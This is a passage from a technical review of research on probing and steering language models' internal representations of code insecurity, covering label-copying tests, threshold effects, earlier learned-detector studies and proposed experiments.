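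Difficult code alone can produce the 56% rate that suggests copying. Suppose 1,334 of the 8,022 secure snippets look dangerous, and the labeller flags 65% of them while the probe independently flags 52%. If neither wrongly flags anything else, they share about 450 false alarms. Suppose also that 728 of the insecure snippets look harmless, and that the labeller misses 62% of these while the probe independently misses 64%. They then share about 288 misses. About 2,060 difficult snippets are therefore enough to reproduce every number in the example, even if the probe learned nothing from the labeller's mistakes.

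Studies of other tasks suggest this is a realistic possibility. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small language models for rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family, which suggests that the questions themselves cause the shared error.

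When two detectors choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, their agreement is some further evidence of a common source. Vulnerability probes can't provide this evidence because a verdict of "secure" or "insecure" has only one wrong answer, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. Even on multiple-choice questions, such agreement can mislead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. It also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

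A control probe can help show whether the original probe repeats its labeller's mistakes because it learned them from the labels or because the snippets are difficult. The researcher trains the control on the same activations and snippets, but with labels from security tests or human reviewers, and measures how many of the original labeller's mistakes it makes. If the control also repeats about half of them, those snippets are probably difficult for any probe on these activations. If it repeats only 20%, most of the 56% comes from the training labels. Ideally, the control's labels would contain as many errors as the labeller's, but at random, because the control might otherwise do better just from having cleaner labels. Burns and colleagues introduced random errors in one experiment by flipping true labels to match a supervisor's accuracy.

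Reading the 450 shared false alarms could also help explain them. If most are safe `execute` calls and the control probe classifies such calls well, the labeller's rule is the likely source. Removing the call from those snippets, as in the earlier tests on `eval`, would show whether the probe's score depends on it.

### Moving the threshold changes who wins

The four cells depend on the threshold above which the probe's score counts as a flag. Lowering it moves some snippets from "labeller only" to "both flag" and others from "neither" to "probe only". In the example, suppose a lower threshold adds 300 snippets of the first kind, 120 of them insecure, and 600 of the second kind, 90 of them insecure:

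| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,800 (75% insecure) | 2,100 (70% insecure) |
| Probe only | 400 (40%) | 1,000 (25%) |
| Labeller only | 600 (30%) | 300 (20%) |
| Neither | 7,200 (4%) | 6,600 (3%) |
| Disagreements that the probe wins | 58% | 38% |
| Probe's precision | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| Probe's recall | 76.3% | 87.0% |
| Repeated-error rate | 56% | 63% |

The probe goes from being right in most disagreements to being wrong in most of them, even though its scores and its ranking of the code are exactly the same. The repeated-error rate changes too. Even a probe that ignores the code repeats some of the labeller's errors. If it flags everything, it repeats all of the labeller's false alarms and none of its misses, for a rate of 66%. If it flags nothing, it repeats only the misses, for a rate of 34%.

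A simple remedy is to set the probe's threshold so that it flags as many snippets as the labeller, here 2,400. The two disagreement cells are then the same size, and the probe is right in most disagreements exactly when its precision and recall are higher than the labeller's. The control probe should flag the same number. Researchers should set both thresholds on other code before the review, so that they can't pick the ones that give the most flattering results. They can reuse the reviewed snippets to try another threshold later, as long as each snippet keeps its original sampling weight.

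Thresholds matter so much because a detector's score can depend mostly on how readily it flags code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven language models on six sets of fix pairs. The models' F1 scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often they flagged both versions of a function, but only 0.16 with how often they judged both correctly. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 0.67, which is also the score of a detector that flags everything. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in 11%.

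Cichoń and Dmitruk compare each model with one that flags any function with a fixed probability p, whatever the code. Given a vulnerable function and its patched version, the fixed-probability model flags only the vulnerable one, which is correct, with probability p(1 − p). It flags only the patched one, which reverses the correct answer, with the same probability. The share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs is therefore zero on average for every p. By this measure, 37 of the 68 models in the full study were statistically indistinguishable from the fixed-probability model.

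They also trained linear probes on the activations of 67 models, with labels mostly from security patches. To avoid the threshold problem, they checked only whether a probe scored the vulnerable version of a function higher than the patched one. Length was a serious confounder, since the patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. On the 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier on weighted word counts. On 125 pairs in which the patch had removed code, the median probe ranked 55% correctly.

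This partly answers the question about length that Wiryadi's similar ranking test left open. The probes pick up more than length, but much of what they pick up seems to be code that patches typically add, such as checks. Cichoń and Dmitruk don't report the probes' accuracy at any threshold, so their ranking test doesn't show how the probes would divide code into the four cells.

### Earlier attempts to check a learned detector by hand

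Nobody appears to have published a four-cell review of a vulnerability probe. The closest precedents are detectors trained on labelled code or warnings, and each covers only part of the design.

In *Neural Bug Finding*, Habib and Pradel (2019) asked how well a neural network could imitate a static analyzer. They ran Error Prone, Google's analyzer for Java, on 112 open-source projects and trained a separate network for each of its 20 most common warnings about methods and expressions. These warnings concern bugs and poor style in general, so few have much to do with security. Each network received only the first 50 tokens of a method.

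When the test data contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged methods, the networks' median precision was 91% and their median recall 94%. With realistic proportions, recall hardly changed but median precision fell below 1%. Precision fell from 98% to 8% for the Error Prone rule that covers classes defining their own `equals` method without a matching `hashCode`. The network had learned to flag the opening words of any ordinary `equals` method, and a small balanced test set contained almost no unflagged methods that began that way.

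Habib and Pradel inspected at least ten test examples for each warning, including true and false positives and negatives. Another Error Prone rule covers calls that depend on the computer's default text encoding, such as `getBytes` on a string. The network for that rule also flagged a call to an unrelated, programmer-defined method named `getBytes`. This is a "probe only" case in which the labeller is right and the network has learned a cruder version of its rule.

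The networks sometimes did well without the information the rule requires. Whether a method needs an `@Override` annotation depends on the parent class, which the network couldn't see. The network still reached about 80% precision with realistic data, largely by recognising common method names such as `toString` and `run`.

These results support the rule-pattern hypothesis for networks trained from scratch on an analyzer's warnings. They are weaker evidence about probes, which are trained on the activations of a model that has already learned a great deal about code. Habib and Pradel also chose an analyzer with a reported false alarm rate below 10%, Error Prone, and treated its labels as correct. Their inspection explains why the networks' predictions differed from the labels, but it can't show how often a network was right and Error Prone wrong.

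Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, did recheck the labels. They studied detectors that predict which warnings from FindBugs, another Java analyzer, developers will act on. Earlier researchers had labelled these warnings by assuming that developers had fixed any warning that was gone from the project two years later, and that any warning still there was a false alarm. Detectors trained on these labels had an average AUROC of almost 1.

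Most of that success came from errors in the experiments. Some of the detectors' input features were calculated from the labels the detectors were supposed to predict, and most of the test warnings also appeared in the training data. After Kang and colleagues fixed both problems, the average AUROC was 0.59.

Two of the authors then independently examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.83 before discussion. They judged that developers had acted on 660 of the warnings (49%) and that 176 (13%) were false alarms. They couldn't tell for 520 (38%), often because a developer had rewritten the surrounding code for other reasons. When Kang and colleagues kept only the confirmed cases among the warnings that had disappeared, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.66 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures).

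Better labels probably account for some of this improvement, but removing the undecided warnings may also have made the set easier. In the same study, there was no improvement when the only surviving warnings kept were those that developers had explicitly marked as false alarms. The reviewers sampled by label alone, not also by the detector's prediction, so the results don't show how many of the rule of thumb's mistakes the detector repeated.

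In *FP-Predictor*, Ohlmer, Schlichtig and Bodden (2026) come closest to asking who is right in a disagreement. They trained a neural network on 431 labelled cases to predict whether a report from CogniCrypt, an analyzer for cryptographic code, is a false alarm, and tested it on 118 reports from a different benchmark. The network's predictions matched the benchmark's labels on 89 of 91 real flaws but on only one of 27 false alarms.

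Ohlmer and colleagues inspected the disputed cases and judged the network's answer defensible in 22 of the 26 supposed false alarms that it had classified as real. Counting those answers as correct raised its accuracy on supposed false alarms from 3.7% to 85.2%. They also accepted its answer on the two disputed flaws, which brought its overall accuracy to 96.6%. An independent revision of the benchmark matches the network's predictions, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

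However, they didn't recheck the 90 cases in which the network's answer matched the benchmark's label, and they don't mention hiding the network's answers from whoever did the inspection. Their standard was also looser than exploitability, because it included poor practices that could justify a warning. Most importantly, the network classified 115 of the 118 reports as real. Classifying every report as real would score 94% on the revised labels, so the review is much better evidence that the benchmark had mislabelled insecure code than that the network can recognise false alarms.

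## Do language models hold a notion of insecurity apart from the code pattern?

A language model may represent insecurity even if a probe on its activations has learned only a labelling rule. Similarly, the models in Wang and colleagues' study could recognise harmful prompts, although the probes on their activations relied on phrasing and trigger words.

Three claims about the model need separate evidence. Insecurity is decodable if a classifier using the model's activations can predict whether code is insecure better than a classifier given only surface features. The representation is general if one direction in the hidden states separates insecure from secure code across many types of flaw, such as SQL injection and buffer overflows. The model uses the representation if removing it would change the code the model writes.

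A probe can detect insecurity even if the model has no general representation of it, because the model may represent each type of flaw separately. The model may also have a general representation but not use it to choose the next token. In Yan and Yao's experiments, a probe's accuracy on an attention head was almost unrelated to that head's effect on the choice between safe and vulnerable code.

### Pairs in the right order, scores that overlap

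Melo and colleagues tested whether insecurity is decodable and general in eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The models read C code in pairs of a vulnerable version and a secure one. There were 1,618 pairs from DeltaSecommits, a collection of commits that fixed known vulnerabilities, 423 from SVEN and 4,101 from PreciseBugs, another collection of real fixes. The main figures come from DeltaSecommits:

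| Task | What the test compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell flaw types apart | Vulnerable code of one type with vulnerable code of another | Median AUROC 0.877 |
| Classify single pieces of code | Any vulnerable version with any fixed version | Peak AUROC 0.648 |
| Order a pair | A vulnerable version with its own fix | 87% to 88% correct |

Melo and colleagues trained linear probes for the first two tasks. For the third, they took the average hidden state of the vulnerable versions at one layer, subtracted the average for the fixed versions, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction d. A held-out pair with hidden states v (vulnerable) and s (secure) is ordered correctly if (v − s)·d is positive, meaning the vulnerable version lies further along d than its fix.

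The second and third results can both hold, although they look contradictory. Suppose, as an invented example, that three vulnerable functions score 2.0, 5.0 and 8.1 along the direction, and their fixed versions score 1.5, 4.4 and 7.5. Each vulnerable function scores higher than its own fixed version. But no cut-off separates the vulnerable functions from the fixed ones, because the fixed version of the third function scores higher than the first two vulnerable functions. The vulnerable function scores higher in only six of the nine possible pairings of a vulnerable function with a fixed one, so the AUROC is 0.67. A function's score depends mostly on what its two versions share, and the fix changes it only slightly.

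The published figures fit this picture. Let δ be the average amount by which a fix lowers the score, τ the standard deviation of that amount from pair to pair, and σ the standard deviation of scores between functions. If everything follows a normal distribution, with Φ as its cumulative distribution function, then

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(δ/τ)

AUROC for single functions = Φ(δ/(σ√2))

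Setting the first to 0.875 gives τ ≈ 0.87δ, and setting the second to 0.648 gives σ ≈ 1.86δ. The two results are therefore compatible if scores vary about twice as much between functions as the effect of a fix varies between pairs. (This is approximate, partly because the 0.648 comes from a separately trained probe and not from d.)

Flaw types are easier to tell apart because they tend to occur in different kinds of code. A function with an SQL injection flaw builds a query, and a function with a buffer overflow copies memory. The fixed versions still do these things, so a probe could probably sort them by their original flaw type about as well. Consistent with this, most pairs of flaw types had an AUROC of at least 0.9, but similar memory errors had only 0.58 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. The 0.877 is evidence that the models represent what the code does, but it doesn't show whether they represent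 the code as insecure.

Melo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is more accessible as a "paired relational signal" than as a category. That phrase describes their analysis better than it describes the model, because the model processed the vulnerable and patched versions of each function separately. Any weak feature that a fix tends to change would produce the same pattern. Length is one such feature in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data. The patched version is usually longer, but the length of a single function reveals little about whether it is vulnerable.

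The low AUROC also depends on how the researchers read the activations. Averaging over all tokens rather than using only the last one raised it by 0.117, which implies a peak of about 0.53 for the last token. A small nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one, with peaks between 0.635 and 0.644. Melo and colleagues leave open whether attention pooling or larger probes would find more.

### Length, and other things that a fix changes

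The vulnerable versions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average, so Melo and colleagues checked whether length explains their results. They removed the part of the activations that the logarithm of code length predicts (residualization), and the peak AUROC for single functions stayed essentially the same, between 0.64 and 0.66 in every model. Length therefore doesn't explain this modest ability to classify single functions.

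The ordering of pairs is the more striking result, and those figures don't settle whether length explains it. A score based only on length would order 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs correctly. The average difference of 20% in DeltaSecommits doesn't show what share such a score would order correctly there, because a few very long functions can dominate an average. Counting the DeltaSecommits pairs in which the vulnerable version is longer would give that baseline.

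The direction's behaviour across layers is another reason for doubt. In Qwen2.5-7B, it already orders 87% of pairs correctly at layer 3. It hardly changes from there to layer 23, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. At layer 27, the last one, the similarity drops to about zero and the share of correctly ordered pairs to 70%. Melo and colleagues describe this as a stable geometry of vulnerability, but layer 3 is very early for a representation of what an attacker could do, and one would expect later layers to refine it.

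One possible explanation is the first token's hidden state. In many language models, it is far larger than any other token's and points in nearly the same direction from the early layers until close to the last. Averaging over n tokens divides this large state by n, so the average depends on the code's length. A direction dominated by this effect would order pairs by length and be just as stable across layers. There is no evidence that this happened in Melo and colleagues' experiment, but recomputing the direction without the first token would be an easy check.

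Melo and colleagues note that their pairs are also "before" and "after" versions of a file, so the direction may capture code changes in general as well as vulnerability. To separate the two, they would need pairs from other kinds of work, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Such data are scarce for C, and the closest dataset they cite has 16 examples in C++. If the direction also distinguished old versions from new ones in refactoring commits, it would be detecting something other than security. Ordinary bug fixes would be a harder control, because they often add checks, as security fixes do.

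The same concern applies to the evidence that the representation is general. Melo and colleagues computed a direction from one family of flaws and tested it on pairs from another. It ordered 83.9% of pairs correctly on average, but only 70% to 75% when injection flaws were involved. Wiryadi's probes also ranked vulnerable functions above their fixes more often than chance on types of flaw absent from their training data. A general notion of insecurity would explain both results. But fixes for memory errors, resource leaks and information disclosure may all tend to add an `if` statement or an early return, while fixes for injection more often replace one call with another. If so, a direction that detected added checks would also transfer well between the first three families and less well to injection.

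### Better than the analyzers, but not by much

Lbath and Amini's detector, REVA, tests decodability on a harder dataset, PrimeVul, which covers 651 C and C++ projects and 121 CWEs. On the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set, REVA's probe was 58.9%, 59.5% and 60.0% accurate with three open models. Three static analyzers, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder, did no better than chance.

The probe can't have reached 60% by copying these tools, because its labels come from patches and the Semgrep findings in its prompt barely predict those labels. The prompt also describes the project's attackers and trust boundaries, the function's callers, and the rest of its file. Removing this repository context lowered validation accuracy by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The loss was also not significant when only the function remained, so most of the signal comes from the function itself.

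Replacing the probe mattered much more. When Lbath and Amini instead asked the model for a yes-or-no verdict on the same prompt, accuracy fell to chance on the validation set and was 7.4 to 8.7 points below the probe's on the test set. The activations therefore contain information about which version was patched that the model's immediate answer does not convey.

The results for pairs resemble those of Melo and colleagues. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the best of the three models, the probe labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed them in 2.3%, so when it separated the two versions, it was right about nine times in ten. In the remaining 75%, it gave both versions the same label and so got one of them right. Its accuracy is therefore 50% plus half the difference between 22.3% and 2.3%, or 60%. In both datasets, the probe's score depends mostly on what the two versions share,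 and the patch usually moves it in the right direction.

Lbath and Amini take the low rate of reversals to suggest that the probe captures "the vulnerability itself" and not surface features common to both versions. Common features can't explain the low rate because they would give both versions the same score, but features that the patch changes, such as length and the number of checks, could. Part of the training loss rewards the probe for ranking each vulnerable function above its benign counterpart, whatever differs between them. Lbath and Amini report no baseline for such features, and in Weissberg and colleagues' study of PrimeVul, code metrics performed as well as small retrained language models.

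Wrong labels explain only part of the gap between 60% and 100%. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) reports that PrimeVul's labels are 86% to 92% accurate, so a perfect detector should score in that range. REVA shows that some information about real vulnerabilities can be decoded without an analyzer's labels, but a single reading of the function yields little of it.

### Can the representation change what the model writes?

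Two studies that also steer the model make stronger claims that models hold more information about security than their code suggests. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* concludes that language models "encode precise internal representations" of vulnerability. It tests three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on pairs of vulnerable and secure functions from SVEN. Each prompt contains a description of the flaw and four labelled examples, followed by the function to classify. The models' yes-or-no answers were 40% to 51% accurate, while linear probes reached 69% with the smallest model and 82% with the largest.

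The accuracies for single flaw types are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten test functions per type. A score of eight out of ten has a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 94%. The overall gap between the probes and the written answers is still too large to be luck. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each flaw type, so the results address whether each type can be decoded, not whether the model has a general representation of insecurity.

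The probes' accuracy also varies between flaw types as one would expect if they detect code patterns. With the largest model, the probes were right on every test function for SQL injection and on 60% for out-of-bounds reads and null pointer errors. A secure SQL query in Python usually passes the user's input as a separate argument, which is visible in one line. Whether a C function reads past the end of a buffer can depend on a length that the program computes elsewhere.

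To steer the models, the researchers built correction vectors from these pairs in four ways and added them to the hidden states whenever a probe detected a risk. The best of the four raised the share of programs that CodeQL passed from 76.8% to 85.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but by only about one point for the smaller and the larger model. When the researchers subtracted the vectors to make the code less secure, two of the four kinds instead raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate, to 78.9% and 80.4%. The paper suggests that adding up the vectors for all flaw types may have cancelled out important directions. Another possibility is that the vectors affect CodeQL's flags for reasons unrelated to security.

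Wendlinger and colleagues used a different kind of contrast. They adapted pairs of secure and insecure code from a synthetic CyberNative dataset, with over 400 pairs for each of Python, C/C++ and Java. They show the model both versions in a prompt, marked (A) and (B), and ask it to choose one. They then append each answer in turn and record the activations at that point. The security vector is the average difference between the activations after the secure answer and those after the insecure one.

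In one pair, the insecure version runs `os.system("ls " + user_input)`, which lets a user add a second command. The secure version passes the user's input to `subprocess.run` as a separate list item. A model could tell the two apart just by which function each one calls.

Comparisons between vectors are more informative. The Python and C++ vectors had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.95 in five models. A list of forbidden Python calls couldn't explain this, because the two languages have different dangerous functions. The vectors might instead represent "the better answer", since every prompt asks for a choice. To test something close to this, Wendlinger and colleagues inserted subtle bugs into correct programs and computed a vector for functional correctness in the same way. Its similarity to the Python security vector was 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder. In Llama, at least,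 the security vector represents more than a general preference for better code.

Wendlinger and colleagues claim that models are often aware of a vulnerability as they write it. They illustrate this with a password function that uses the outdated MD5 algorithm. Its tokens point away from the security vector, while those of a secure version point towards it. This is weak support, because `md5` is itself a rule pattern and one example can't show how often models are aware of a vulnerability.

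Steering provides better evidence. Wendlinger and colleagues added the Python security vector at one layer while the models wrote code. They first tested it on CodeGuard+, a benchmark with 91 prompts, and counted a program as insecure if either CodeQL or SonarQube, another analyzer, flagged it. The share of programs that were both functional and secure rose by 1 to 8 points in six models. For CWEval, which covers five programming languages, they used its security tests, so no analyzer's rules entered the result:

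| Model | Functional and secure, unsteered | Functional and secure, steered | Secure share of functional programs, unsteered | Secure share of functional programs, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 16.8% | 41% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8% | 20.1% | 40% | 49% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 20.1% | 47% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 18.9% | 42% | 47% |

(The last two columns follow from the published pass rates.)

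The gains are small, but they appear in all four models and are not just gains in functionality. They are the best evidence in any of these studies that a direction computed from secure and insecure code affects real security. Because the vector came from Python pairs, any gains in Go or JavaScript would be harder to attribute to particular Python calls, but the paper reports only combined results for the five languages.

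A vector can change the code even if the model doesn't rely on it when nobody intervenes. If the model does rely on it, pushing the activations the other way should make the code less secure. When this was tried on CodeGuard+, the share of distinct, compilable programs that passed the analyzers fell by 6 to 8 percentage points in four models but didn't change in Llama-2 or Llama-3.1. Larger pushes are hard to interpret because they can break programs, and a program that does nothing has little for an analyzer to flag. In Llama-3.1, larger pushes in either direction raised the share that passed, while fewer programs worked. A more direct experiment would remove only the activations' component along the security vector as the model writes, then run security tests on the programs that still work.

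### What a circuit in Gemma can establish

Al Atiiq and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul and traced which attention heads and neurons affected how it classified them. The five heads that differed most between the two classes had more narrowly focused attention when the code was safe. The researchers concluded that the model mainly detects safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none.

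Their interventions are evidence against this. If a head detects safety, switching it off should make safe code look vulnerable. When they switched off one of the five heads, the model still classified 95.1% of the safe functions correctly, but only 61.5% of the vulnerable ones. Disabling all of layer 11 had a similar but larger effect, reducing these figures to 64.9% and 6.0%.

These tests included only functions that Gemma had classified correctly, so disabling parts of the model could only lower its accuracy. The published percentages match 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, which suggests that Gemma already tended to answer "safe". Disabling parts of it may have pushed more of its answers towards that default. Some components do matter for Gemma's answers, because switching off just 20 neurons in layer 7 halved its detection of vulnerable functions. But the experiments don't show whether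 those neurons represent insecurity or a code pattern, and they didn't test any code that Gemma wrote.

### Is there a single notion to find?

Some of the disagreement over these results is about what a notion of insecurity would be. On one view, whether a snippet is insecure depends on the program around it. `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` is dangerous if an attacker can choose a huge n, and harmless if n is always 10. The security researchers in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* couldn't confirm a single vulnerability from the function alone. If the same function can be secure in one program and insecure in another, a model that has read only the function can't represent in its hidden states whether it is secure. A probe could then detect only signs that tend to accompany insecurity, and one would expect the overlapping scores in Melo and colleagues' data.

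This argument is convincing about snippets but less so about models. A model that reads the function together with its callers and a description of the attacker has the missing information and could represent whether the function is insecure, though it might need several steps to work that out. Melo and colleagues start from the observation that language models can find previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems, even though probes classify poorly when the model has only read the code once. Both could be true if the model reaches a judgement only while it reasons in writing. Lbath and Amini plan to test this by probing a model after it has written its own short analysis.

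The other position is that human expertise may also consist of patterns. A security reviewer who sees `verify=False` recognises the argument just as CodeQL does. Unlike CodeQL, she then adjusts her verdict according to whether an attacker can reach the network and whether the request carries anything worth stealing. Her knowledge of certificates might be only this pattern and these conditions, and her knowledge of SQL injection might be another pattern with other conditions. On this view, researchers should not require a model to have a single direction for insecurity, because the expert may have nothing like it.

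REVA's ablations are consistent with both positions. Repository context made no significant difference, which could mean that the functions in PrimeVul usually contain enough evidence on their own. It could also mean that the probe relies on signs that merely accompany vulnerability and ignores the conditions that make code vulnerable. Lbath and Amini expect context to matter more for flaws that span several functions.

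A better test would keep the code identical and change only the setting:

```python
# Setting 1: url is a test server on this machine. payload contains sample data.
# Setting 2: url is a payment provider's server. payload contains card numbers.
requests.post(url, data=payload, verify=False)
```

The model would read one of the two settings before the code, and the probe would read only the hidden states of the code's tokens. The code is the same both times, so any difference in the score must come from the setting. A probe for the rule pattern should give the same score in both settings, while a probe for insecurity should give a higher score in the second setting, where the code is more dangerous. Researchers would need controls in which words such as "payment" appear but don't affect the danger, because the probe might react to the words alone. They would also need to test many kinds of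 flaw.

Every probe might fail to respond correctly to the setting, even when trained on verified labels that depend on it, while the model still gives the right answer after reasoning in writing. This would favour the view that the model forms no notion of insecurity for a probe to find when it reads the code once. If probes do respond correctly, the model represents at least some of the conditions an expert would consider, but that result alone wouldn't show whether it has one notion of insecurity or many conditional patterns.

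An invented function could help distinguish a general notion of insecurity from a collection of memorised patterns. Researchers could tell the model that a fictional library has a function `blend`, which runs its argument as an operating system command. They would then test code that passes a visitor's text to `blend` and code that passes it a fixed string. The model can't have learned a pattern for `blend` in training. If a probe trained only on other flaws scored the code with the visitor's text higher, and the order reversed when the documentation said that only fixed strings were dangerous, memorised patterns would be a poor explanation. If the probe responded to settings for familiar flaws but failed on invented ones, the model's knowledge would look more like a collection of separate cases.

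Removing directions while the model writes code would also give evidence of whether it uses them. If removing one direction led the model to write working programs that failed security tests for injection, memory errors and missing authorization, the model would be relying on something general. If each direction affected only one type of flaw, that would suggest the model's knowledge consists of many patterns, each with its own conditions.
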